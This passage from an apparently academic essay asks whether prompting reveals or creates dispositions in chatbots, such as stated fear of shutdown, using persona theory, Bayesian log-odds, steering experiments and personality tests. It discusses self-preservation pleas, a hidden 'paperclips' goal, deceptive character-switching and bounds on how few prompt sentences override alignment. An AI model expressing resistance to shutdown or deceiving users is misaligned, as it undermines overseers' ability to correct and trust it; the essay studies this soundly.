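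In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its private reasoning, a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model finished the thought with "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and the researchers think it extremely implausible that the model's post-training would have encouraged that goal. Their opening required the speaker to have some secret goal, and the training text provided a familiar one. The speaker of that passage wants to make paperclips, but it does not follow that Claude wants to in other conversations.

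The character that matters most in practice is the one developers train a chatbot to play. Marks and colleagues describe this training in their persona selection model, which summarizes ideas that many others had already discussed. According to the model, a network learns to simulate many different characters from its original training text, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Like janus, Marks and colleagues are more willing to attribute goals and beliefs to the character than to the network. They expect people to be able to predict a chatbot's behavior from the Assistant's traits, just as a reader can predict what a well-drawn character in a novel will do next.

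*The void* argues that developers began with a very thin description, roughly "helpful, honest and harmless", of a kind of speaker that did not yet exist in the training text. The model had to fill in the rest, partly from whatever people had written about AI. Anthropic's *assistant axis* says that even the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is. If the description says nothing about how the Assistant regards being switched off, a transcript in which it objects does not reveal a trait the character already had, and the trait may have been created by the answer.

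Several replies to *the void* dispute how empty the character is. Chris Leong pointed out that companies now write detailed specifications of how their assistants should behave. Evan Hubinger supposed, for illustration, that there were only a good and a bad character. He guessed that more public discussion of AI misbehavior might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, a factor of about four, and that post-training then has a far larger effect. Richard Ngo doubted that the emptiness is unique to machines, since a child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves and work out the details later.

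Training, too, can seem either to reveal a character or to create one. The persona selection model suggests that the Assistant's traits existed before post-training. In support, Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to behaving like the Assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Nostalgebraist prefers to describe training as making a character out of nothing, and asks what earlier being training is supposed to have tamed. The two descriptions are compatible if the traits existed separately and the developers were the first to combine them.

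It is still an open question whether a character can have dispositions of its own. Keeling and Street think it can, and they use a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this test, a thing has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it allows efficient and accurate predictions that a lower-level description would not. They apply the test to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next outburst from her love of order at court. But he can predict it just as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and knows how the queen should act, and that method still works if Roberta steps out of her part. The queen's traits are therefore facts about Roberta. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different because there is no player behind it, and their argument depends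 heavily on that claim.

### The three transcripts

For each transcript, the table shows the result of treating the weights, the conversation or the character as the thing that has the disposition. We assume that repeated runs of the same context usually produce the sentence, since a single run might be a fluke.

| Bearer | Neutral transcript | Frightened-robot transcript | Forty-turn transcript |
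|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Reveals a tendency to write the sentence after a plain question | Reveals a tendency to write it on this instruction | Reveals a tendency to write it after these forty turns |
| Weights with the conversation | Reveals a tendency that the conversation had when it opened | The instruction creates the tendency | The turns create the tendency little by little |
| Character | Reveals a trait of the Assistant, unless the reply made the trait up | Shows a trait that the user gave to the robot | Depends on whether the speaker is still the Assistant |

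The last cell is the hardest to fill in because two descriptions fit. One could say that the Assistant was still speaking at the end and had changed its outlook, as a person might, or that a different character had gradually replaced it. Shanahan and colleagues allow for both when they write that a conversation can extend the original role or overwrite it. Keeling and Street would ask whether the speaker's states form an overlapping chain, with later ones depending on earlier ones, and in a gradual conversation they probably do. But the model's probabilities could be exactly the same under both descriptions. If so, more samples would not decide between them, and whether the conversation revealed something about the Assistant depends on whether one chooses to count the final speaker as the Assistant.

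### Agency outside the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. People often draw it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In that case, a plea for survival shows at most what the Assistant wants. If the network is a shoggoth, the plea may be part of the act, and the creature's own goals could be quite different.

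A network might learn a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, and Alice never gets the question. The user gets a false impression of what the system knows, though neither character has a disposition to deceive. The disposition belongs to the weights, and someone who interviewed each character separately would miss it.

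Marks and colleagues also consider a human-like character who plays the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. An unfaithful actor might have Hamlet call for higher wages for actors. Or the network may be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant slowly goes bad. The Assistant would then behave badly because of the plot, without having planned to.

### Models trained to act

The simulator theory originally described networks trained only to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps toward a result, such as editing a program until it passes its tests. This training makes successful steps more likely, whether or not any writer in the original text would have taken them. After enough of it, asking "Who would write this?" may no longer be a good way to predict what the model does. In a reply to *the void*, the AI researcher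 David Krueger raised a related worry that some characters may make the model more likely to simulate them and influence how it plays the others, so that the simulator view becomes less accurate over time.

Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can produce agency without any character. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on human games, so there was nobody in their training data to portray.

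They give two reasons to expect something different from language models. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has. The evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests post-training adds little, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models learned to solve hard chess puzzles apparently from scratch. Second, a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals has an easy way to pursue goals itself, because adapting that machinery should take less change than building new machinery, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

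Both reasons could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, and Marks and colleagues say so about the first. They add that the persona selection model did not seem to become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though this is an impression from working with the models every day rather than a measurement. Training could also preserve a network's machinery for simulating people but change the Assistant until it resembled nobody in the training text. A character would then still have the goals, but knowing how people behave would be little help in predicting it.

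Text that models write outside the Assistant's part is more direct evidence. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming file and continued the file. An alien with steady goals would presumably have shown some sign of them. In another test, a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 variants, it favored whichever outcome led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability.

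In the coin test, the Assistant's preferences affected words that were not the Assistant's. This could be because the network has acquired those preferences (the shoggoth view) or because the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes (the operating-system view). Either way, post-training created a tendency in the weights that affects more than one character's lines. The result also weakens Keeling and Street's argument. They cite the programming-file behavior as evidence that there is no player behind the character, but the coin test, which comes from the same article, suggests that there may be at least a slight one.

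The objection does not affect the premises of the argument that the distinction is empty, but it changes where goals might be found. If the objection is right, the weights themselves may have something like goals, and statements about fearing shutdown may be poor evidence of what those goals are.

### Whether choosing a bearer only moves the problem

A skeptic will object that if the answer depends on which thing has the disposition, people can pick the answer that blames whomever they want to blame. Someone who wants to blame the developer can attribute the disposition to the weights and say that every transcript reveals it, while someone who wants to blame the user can attribute it to the conversation and say that the forty turns created it.

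They would not necessarily be contradicting each other, and each claim can be tested. If the tendency belongs to the weights, the sentence should also appear when people who have never discussed preferences ask in a new conversation. If it belongs to one conversation, it should disappear in a new chat and return when the old transcript is pasted in. If a different company's model writes the sentence as readily when given the same forty turns, the disposition owes more to the transcript than to anything specific to the first model's weights. A character's trait should follow the character from one conversation to another, and perhaps from one model to another. Keeling and Street mention the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that passes from one man to another.

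The skeptic is also right that, even after someone has chosen a bearer, nothing in the transcript shows where the bearer stops and the stimulus starts. All forty turns could be a single long stimulus that the weights were disposed to respond to all along. Or the first thirty-nine could be part of the bearer, so that the last question only triggers a disposition the conversation already had.

Attributing the disposition to the weights is difficult because they have far too many dispositions. They are disposed to write a sentence expressing fear of shutdown after one forty-turn conversation, and equally disposed to write a soup recipe after another. People who say that a model has a hidden fear of shutdown mean something about how it responds in general, before anyone has given it a reason to sound afraid, and not only that some exact text would make it express fear.

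## Latent disposition as prior probability

One way to describe a model's disposition to sound afraid is to state the prior probability of frightened speakers, which is the weight the model assigns them before the prompt includes any reason for fear. On this proposal, a disposition is latent in a model to the extent that its prior probability is high. A prompt that brings out the disposition has mostly revealed it if the odds were nearly even beforehand, and mostly created it if they were a million to one against.

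### Dividing the odds between the model and the prompt

Suppose that a model is a mixture of two speakers: F, who fears being shut down, and A, who doesn't. Their priors P(F) and P(A) add up to 1, and each speaker has some probability of producing any given text c. Once c is in the context, Bayes' rule gives the new weight of F:

P(F | c) = P(F) × P(c | F) / P(c)

The formula for A is the same with A in place of F. Dividing the first by the second removes P(c):

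P(F | c) / P(A | c) = [P(F) / P(A)] × [P(c | F) / P(c | A)]

Each side is now a matter of odds, the ratio of one probability to another. Taking logarithms (natural ones throughout) turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio

Log odds are zero when the two speakers are equally likely and negative when F is less likely. In the first section's example, a frightened robot had weight 0.02 and a composed assistant 0.98, so the log prior odds were about −3.9. The robot was fifty times as likely as the assistant to say the line added to the context, which contributes +3.9. The sum is about zero, so the robot's weight rose to about one half. The proposal treats the −3.9 as the disposition already in the model and the +3.9 as what the prompter added.

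The prompt's contribution differs across the three transcripts. In the neutral transcript, the question "What can you tell me about yourself?" contributes almost nothing because either speaker might easily receive it, so the reply reflects the prior. The instruction in the frightened-robot transcript contributes a great deal. In the forty-turn transcript, the log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term for each turn, so in principle we could see which turns contributed most.

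The model wrote half of those turns, but its own replies can't change the weights on average. Suppose the robot has weight 0.02 and the model is about to say whether it has preferences. The robot would answer "I might" with probability 0.5 and the assistant with probability 0.1, and otherwise each would deny having them. The model then says "I might" about 11 percent of the time, which raises the robot's weight to 0.093. The other 89 percent of the time it denies having preferences, which lowers the weight to 0.011. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is still 0.02. The robot's weight can rise a lot by chance in a single conversation, but if forty-turn conversations reliably end with a frightened speaker, the user's turns must be causing the shift, including through the user's choice of which replies to encourage.

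### Estimating the two parts in real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether the odds in real chatbots divide up this way. They used personality questionnaires, in which the model answers whether it would make each statement. The five main traits were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has a thousand items, and "yes" fits the trait on half of them. Post-trained models initially give these traits low probability. The researchers put up to 128 other items, with answers that fit the trait, in the context before the final question.

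They also steered the models, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a network's internal activity while it runs. They found the pattern by comparing the network's average activity on answers that fit the trait with its average activity on answers that don't. With N examples in the context and steering of strength m, their equation is:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−δ)

Here b is the log prior odds, and the last term is the evidence from the examples. According to Bigelow and his co-authors, steering changes the prior, because it shifts the log odds by the same amount, a·m, whatever the context contains.

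The researchers fitted the four constants a, b, γ and δ separately for each model and trait, then predicted results for steering strengths they had left out of the fitting. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five traits. The equation also predicted the crossover, the number of examples at which the trait becomes more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Results for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were similar, though the crossover correlation for Qwen was lower, at 0.91. The equation fit the much larger Llama-3.1-70B just as well, but that model adopted the traits after only a few examples.

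As an invented example, let γ = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, with no steering, so that the log odds are b + 1.5√N. The table gives the probability of an answer that fits the trait in two models with different priors.

| Examples in the context | Model with b = −6 | Model with b = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% |
| 9 | 18% | 82% |
| 16 | 50% | 95% |
| 25 | 82% | 99% |

The first model crosses over at 16 examples and the second at 4. In the first model, the log odds rise fastest at the beginning, when the probability is still too low for anyone to notice. Someone watching that model would see almost nothing happen over the first four examples and then a rapid change, and might conclude that the conversation had created a new personality at around the tenth, even though the log odds do not jump there.

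If a = 2, steering the first model at strength 1.5 adds 3 to its log odds and makes its column identical to the second model's. Four examples would also have added 3. An observer who sees only that the model now gives the answer 5 percent of the time can't tell whether someone altered its internal activity or put four examples in its context. The same difficulty arises with Martin's wires, which carry the same current whether or not a machine made them live. An observer needs the whole pattern of responses, or access to the network, to separate the prior from the evidence.

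Steering had no clear effect on one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, perhaps because the researchers' way of finding the pattern didn't suit it. In the other models, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers. Very strong steering pushed the answers toward an equal split between "yes" and "no", even after many examples, as one would expect if it had broken the network's processing rather than changed a prior. The fit was also weaker (0.87) for traits that models are biased toward from the start, such as an interest in science.

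The equation describes averages over a hundred random sets of examples, so it is less informative about any single conversation. Its evidence term also departs from textbook Bayesian reasoning, in which the sixteenth example should count as much as the first if the examples are independent. In the invented case, the first example adds 1.5 to the log odds and the sixteenth adds only 0.19. If every example had added 1.5, the first model would have crossed over after four examples instead of sixteen.

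### What post-training does to the prior

People sometimes say that post-training hides a model's bad behavior without removing it. The division of the odds gives this claim an exact meaning, and Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested it. With two competing tasks and n examples of the first, their law implies:

log odds = log(ρ₁/ρ₂) + K·n·log(P₁/P₂)

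Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the priors of the tasks, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each task gives to an example, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. Post-training could change the first term, so that the model starts out further from the bad behavior, or the second, so that examples of the behavior no longer have the same effect.

The researchers first trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five random sources. When they trained these models further on text from only one source, the fitted prior shifted abruptly toward that source, while small amounts of this training had little effect on the models' knowledge of the others. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one text over another. It altered the models' knowledge as well, and even made them worse at predicting the source it was supposed to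 favor.

Arora and colleagues then compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and three personality questionnaires. The post-trained version had lower priors for the unwanted behavior, but with enough examples the weight of that behavior still rose to its maximum. This suggests that post-training mostly changed the prior. However, several curves with no Bayesian interpretation fit the data from real models about equally well, so Arora and colleagues claim only that the Bayesian reading is compatible with how the models behave.

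If post-training lowers the prior, the same disposition can be latent in a base model and barely latent in the chatbot made from it. Suppose that frightened speakers have a prior of 1 in 50 before post-training and 1 in a million afterward. On this definition, a user who coaxes a plea for survival out of the chatbot has done far more to produce it than someone who gets the same plea from the base model. That seems to describe the user's effort correctly. But people who call the fear "hidden" are often thinking of the base model's prior, or of the chatbot's continued ability to portray a frightened speaker perfectly well, and both are compatible with the chatbot's low prior.

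### How little text a tiny prior requires

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, wrote a model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component with prior p and a well-behaved component with prior 1 − p. They scored every sentence from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good. They proved that the prompt length sufficient to overcome a low p grows only with log(1/p).

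The theorem needs two assumptions. The bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number whatever the prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable, in that each sentence typical of the bad component adds, on average, more than β to the log odds in its favor. Then there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score to within ε of that negative number, and its length in sentences need be no more than:

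(1/β) × (log(1/p) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about e^β, so the number of sentences needed to raise its probability from p to near certainty grows with log(1/p). If p is about 1 in 485 million, log(1/p) is 20. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is then (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4 sentences. A prior a million times smaller would raise the bound only to about 3.8 sentences.

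These values are realistic by the researchers' estimates. In experiments on Llama models with two behaviors, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated log(1/p) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20. The formula gives an upper limit on the prompt length needed, so shorter prompts may work. If the operator begins with instructions to behave well, the limit grows in proportion to the length of those instructions, and in a conversation it also grows with the length of the model's replies. An early refusal is evidence for the well-behaved component, and the user then has to outweigh that evidence.

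This result makes the proposal harder to apply. The prompter in the example wrote only two or three sentences, so something in the weights must have supplied everything else about how the bad component talks. The prior doesn't account for that. It was so low that nobody would have seen the behavior in ordinary use, which makes it seem natural to say that the prompter created it. We could instead call a behavior latent whenever some prompt can produce it, but that is a separate definition with its own problems.

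A behavior can have a lower prior and still be easier to prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in a post-trained model as in its base version, and conjectured that post-training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training raises log(1/p) from 4 to 20 and β from 2 to 10. The prior falls from about 1 in 55 to 1 in 485 million, but the bound on prompt length also falls, from 3.8 sentences to 2.4. By this definition, the behavior is far less latent after post-training, even though a shorter prompt is enough to guarantee it.

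### Choosing the speakers

So far we have taken the set of speakers as given, but the same model can be described as a mixture of many different sets. Suppose a model pleads for its life in 1 percent of its replies to a plain question. The mixture could include a speaker with weight 0.01 who always pleads, or one with weight 0.1 who pleads a tenth of the time. Both mixtures could produce the same distribution of single replies, but the prior probability of a "frightened speaker" would be ten times as high in the second.

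Longer transcripts can help distinguish the two mixtures. If the user asks twice in one conversation, the first mixture produces pleas both times in 1 percent of conversations, and the second in only 0.1 percent. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) points out that long runs of a model's output can determine the hidden mixture, though single predictions can't. This works only if each speaker has steady habits, so that someone with a one-in-ten chance of pleading on the first question has the same chance on the second.

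There is also some evidence that a fitted prior can match the actual mix of sources in the training text. Arora and his colleagues knew that their artificial text drew equally on five sources, and the priors they recovered from the small models were roughly equal. Nobody has a comparable list of the sources of a commercial model's training text, let alone of the speakers in it.

Wolf and his co-authors acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the components from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B's chat version to display the bad behavior and used it as a stand-in. They argue that the copy should resemble the true component if the original training text resembled the text they used. Even if it does, their range for log(1/p) measures how far the model was from the stand-in. A copy with more or less extreme training could have given a different prior for what most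 people would call the same behavior.

A related problem is that any speaker has a tiny prior if we describe it in enough detail. Suppose that 1 speaker in 100 fears being shut down, 1 in 20 of those is a robot, and 1 in 1,000 of those robots is called Tobias. A robot called Tobias that fears being shut down then has a prior of 1 in 2 million. An ordinary assistant also has a tiny prior once we specify its exact opinions on jazz and cheese. If a low prior meant that the prompter had created the speaker, every detailed character would be the prompter's creation.

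One fix is to compare speakers who differ only in the trait that matters. We would estimate how likely the model is to make Tobias frightened, given that it is writing as a robot called Tobias. The name and the profession then cancel out of the odds. A user who asks for a robot and gets a frightened one has learned that the model tends to write robots that way. This is worth knowing, but it is a prior for robots, which may be quite different from the prior for the assistant that answers the neutral question.

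### Whether models update like a mixture

If speakers have steady habits, a model's own words shouldn't change its predictions on average, just as they don't change the average weight of each speaker. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested this with lists whose order doesn't matter, such as flips of a biased coin. They gave the model n items and let it continue the list. For every z and every k, a mixture of steady sources must satisfy:

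P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ)

The chance of heads on the next flip must equal the chance of heads several flips later, averaged over all the flips the model might generate in between. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If it fails, the model's predictions drift as it generates more flips, even though those flips add no information about the coin.

After 50 flips, most models passed when they wrote another 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they wrote another 100. There were also clear failures with lists of random numbers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records. The researchers concluded that the models' learning from context was not Bayesian. They acknowledged that their data were small and artificial. The models are also now old.

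Later work is more mixed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. On average, its probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. When the researchers began the list of answers with a few from ordinary runs, most of the shift disappeared. Stable average probabilities are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. The prior could also be either the probabilities before the first answer or the ones the model settles into, and the proposal doesn't specify which.

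Gupta, Corona and colleagues also used biased coins in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), and found that models updated in a broadly Bayesian way from poor starting points. This supports the proposal, since a prior can be badly wrong about coins and still be the model's prior. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), by contrast, models that didn't reason before answering did not update accurately in either of two test environments. But those tests measure how well a model can work out which hypothesis is true. A model might do this badly and still shift weight between speakers in a regular way, much as a person who can't calculate probabilities may still recognize a voice.

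Order effects are a more direct problem, because models often give different predictions when someone shuffles the same examples, whereas a Bayesian mixture of steady sources would ignore the order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that this doesn't simply refute the Bayesian account, because one can measure how much order reduces predictive accuracy. Their measure is logarithmic, like the two terms of the log odds, so it could indicate how far to trust an estimated prior. An error of 0.5 would matter little to a prior of −6, but an error of 5 would make it nearly worthless. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, reviews the conflicting results and suggests that models may be Bayesian in only some settings, depending on training data and prompt design.

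These failures count against the assumption that speakers have steady habits. They don't affect the arithmetic of the log odds, which holds for any way of writing a model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture. We can always explain a drift by adding a speaker who starts out calm and grows more frightened the longer he talks. His later fear was part of him from the beginning, so it belongs to the prior, even though nothing in his first lines shows it. If we allow speakers like this, the forty-turn transcript could reveal a man who was always going to become afraid, and the definition becomes much less useful for identifying anything a conversation created.

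### Where to start counting

A prior is supposed to be the probability a model gives to a kind of speaker before the context supplies evidence, but a model always has some context. A base model has the least at the start of a document. Its prior for frightened speakers there reflects how often they appear in documents in general, most of which are not conversations with an AI.

The start of a document is a strange place to look for a chatbot's prior, because developers train chatbots on conversations in a special format. Without that format, a chatbot may not act as an assistant, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6 and the cat poem. The constant b in Bigelow and colleagues' equation gives the log odds after a formatted question about whether the model would say a certain thing, so it is not a prior in the absence of context. Different wording might have produced a different b.

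Asking a model for its prior doesn't avoid the problem, because the probability it states also depends on context and need not match the probabilities with which it generates text. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), researchers had people and language models estimate probabilities in a case about who had performed a surgery, and varied the order of the questions. In one order, all 210 of Claude's final estimates were exactly 1, while in another the median was 0.95. The order affected people too, but less.

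The choice of starting point can change how much of the shift we attribute to the user. Suppose the log odds of a frightened speaker are −6 in an empty chat and −9 after a company's standing instructions, and a user's messages then add 9, bringing them to zero. If we count from the empty chat, 3 of those 9 only reversed the effect of the company's instructions, and the conversation as a whole added 6. If we count from the company's instructions, the prior was −9 and the user overcame all of it. Both calculations are correct, and the model's weights don't determine which starting point to use.

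For a chatbot, a reasonable starting point might be the conversations that people ordinarily have with it. But these have different instructions and opening questions, and each gives its own log odds. Averaging over them would produce a single probability, but it would measure how often the behavior appears across a range of contexts that someone has to choose, rather than describe the model before any context.

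## Latent disposition as robustness across contexts

A tester can look for a model's tendencies across many contexts instead of before any context. On this proposal, a disposition is latent in a model to the extent that it is robust, meaning that the behavior appears in a large share of a stated range of contexts. A prompter has revealed the behavior if most other prompts in that range would also have produced it, and has created it if hardly any would. This applies Manley and Wasserman's account of fragility to models, with prompts in place of the ways an object could be dropped.

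### Choosing the contexts

Let D be a probability distribution over contexts. The robustness of a behavior is its average probability over D:

R(D) = Σ D(c) × P(behavior | c), summed over all contexts c

A tester can estimate R by drawing contexts from D, running the model once on each and counting how often the behavior occurs, but choosing D is harder.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes "I do not want to be shut down" in 2 percent of ordinary chats and 70 percent of long emotional ones. If 99 percent of chats are ordinary, the overall rate is R = 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.70, or about 2.7 percent. If the two kinds are equally common, R is 36 percent. If a behavior counts as a disposition when R passes 10 percent, the model lacks this disposition in the first case and has it in the second. R passes 10 percent when long emotional chats make up about 12 percent of the total.

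The two mixes could describe two products built on the same weights, such as a tax helper and a companion app. The definition then implies that a model can acquire a disposition by being used in a different product. This is odd if the disposition belongs to the weights alone, but less odd if, as Hájek thinks, a thing's surroundings regularly help determine its dispositions.

Weighting every possible context equally would avoid favoring any product, but nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so R would mostly measure how the model responds to gibberish. Weighting contexts by real usage would better reflect what customers will see, but usage changes from month to month, and this weighting gives almost no weight to the unusual conversations that safety testers worry about most.

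A tester could also report the 2 percent and the 70 percent separately and let readers weight them for their own mix of chats. The two rates are more informative than any single average, but they still depend on the tester's choice to sort chats by length and emotion. The long emotional chats might include some about grief, where the sentence never appears, and some about the model's own future, where it nearly always does.

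### Rewording a question and asking a different one

If a model has a real disposition, the resulting behavior should persist when a prompt is reworded. The behavior can disappear when the stimulus changes, without casting doubt on the disposition. A fragile glass should break whether a steel spoon or an equally heavy silver one hits it, but it need not break when someone breathes on it. Similarly, a model disposed to object to being shut down should object whether the user asks "Do you mind being switched off?" or "Does it bother you when someone turns you off?" It need not raise the subject when the user wants a soup recipe.

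A single value of R combines the two kinds of change. In the invented example below, a tester asks two models about shutdown in three wordings, either at the start of a chat or after a long emotional conversation. The figures show how often each model writes the sentence.

| Model | At the start of a chat | After an emotional conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, 2%, 2% | 70%, 70%, 70% |
| B | 0%, 0%, 6% | 30%, 80%, 100% |

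Both models average 2 percent in the first situation and 70 percent in the second, so they have the same R under every mix of the two. But Model A's replies depend only on the situation, while Model B's also depend on the wording. A tester who used only the third wording would have overestimated Model B's tendency to write the sentence.

It isn't always clear whether two wordings ask the same question. "Terminate" suggests science fiction and "switch off" suggests a household appliance, so on the simulator theory each word is evidence about the kind of text and who is speaking. Testers therefore need to decide which questions mean the same thing before they see the model's answers. Otherwise they could defend any supposed disposition by saying that every wording that failed to elicit it asked a different question.

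A change of stimulus can look like inconsistency. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) assigned personas to five models, such as a happy person or an economically left-wing one, and compared how the personas came across in surveys, essays, social media posts and chats. Scores ranged from 0 for complete consistency to 1 for none. With Llama-3.3 70B, the happy and sad personas scored 0.07 and the political ones 0.40. But the chat questions were about matters such as family, music and free time, and the researchers counted neutral answers as inconsistent. A model with a left-wing persona can answer a question about music neutrally without having abandoned the persona.

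### What personality questionnaires measure

Psychologists usually measure a trait by asking about it in many ways and checking whether the answers agree. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to 18 models. They repeatedly gave the models two personality tests and 11 tests of related characteristics. They checked the results for reliability, which includes whether answers to the same test agree, and for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure.

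*LMLPA* (2024), which proposes another personality test for language models, says this study stood out for making such checks but still relied on the models' descriptions of themselves. The study's researchers also produced many of the responses by adding different descriptions of people and personalities to the prompt. If a prompt describes an outgoing person and the model then scores as outgoing on two separate tests, the tests have probably measured something real, but the prompt supplied that personality. Such agreement is good evidence that questionnaires can detect a character someone has set up, but much weaker evidence that the model had a personality beforehand.

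Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested models without assigned personas. They gave 56 post-trained models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had already answered, along with 24 measures of risk-taking. Their method depends on reversed items. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one, because an anxious person would agree with the first and disagree with the second. They model each answer as:

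answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the strength of the trait, and k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. The term b is response bias, a tendency to give high or low answers whatever the item is about.

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person with a trait level of θ = 4 and no bias toward agreeing answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A model with an average trait level of θ = 3 and an agreement bias of +1 answers 4 to both. The two would get the same score on a questionnaire with only ordinary items, but the model would appear unusually calm on one with only reversed items.

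The researchers compared each respondent's average answer to ordinary items with its average answer to reversed ones. People who gave higher answers to the ordinary items tended to give lower answers to the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five main personality traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. The share of the steady differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of these differences among models (84 percent for neuroticism) and 9 to 16 percent among people (9 percent for neuroticism).

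Bias can also make a model look reliable. When nearly all the items on a test were worded in the same direction, the models' answers were consistent enough that a psychologist would normally infer a coherent trait, but this consistency fell to nearly zero on tests where about half the items were reversed. Tasks in which the models chose between gambles had the same problem, because a model that tends to pick option B looks risk-seeking if B is usually the risky option.

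These figures concern differences between models, so a trait that all models had equally would not add to them. Strong shared traits do not seem to explain the result, however, because Meyer and her co-authors estimated that most models were near the middle of the scale on each trait. The bias was smaller in proprietary models than in open ones, though still larger than in people. The researchers ran the models without randomness and treated each as a single respondent, so they did not test how a persona would change the results.

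The bias was fairly stable within each model, at least on tests of the same type, so by the robustness definition these models had a disposition to choose answers toward one end of a scale. But robustness can show that a model has a steady tendency without identifying what that tendency is. Without the reversed items, testers would have found a robust pattern and called it anxiety or calm.

Meyer and colleagues don't settle whether models lack dispositions of the usual kind or the tests don't suit them. An item such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for something without a body. Meyer and colleagues point to newer methods that collect open-ended responses to many paraphrases of each statement. These methods would separate the effects of wording and content more directly.

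### Stated traits and actual behavior

Even a perfectly balanced questionnaire measures only what models write about themselves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 post-trained models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Other tasks measured risk-taking, social bias and honesty about uncertainty.

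About 24 percent of the links between a stated trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. After being told to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable, but the effect on how often they gave in to the user was small and inconsistent.

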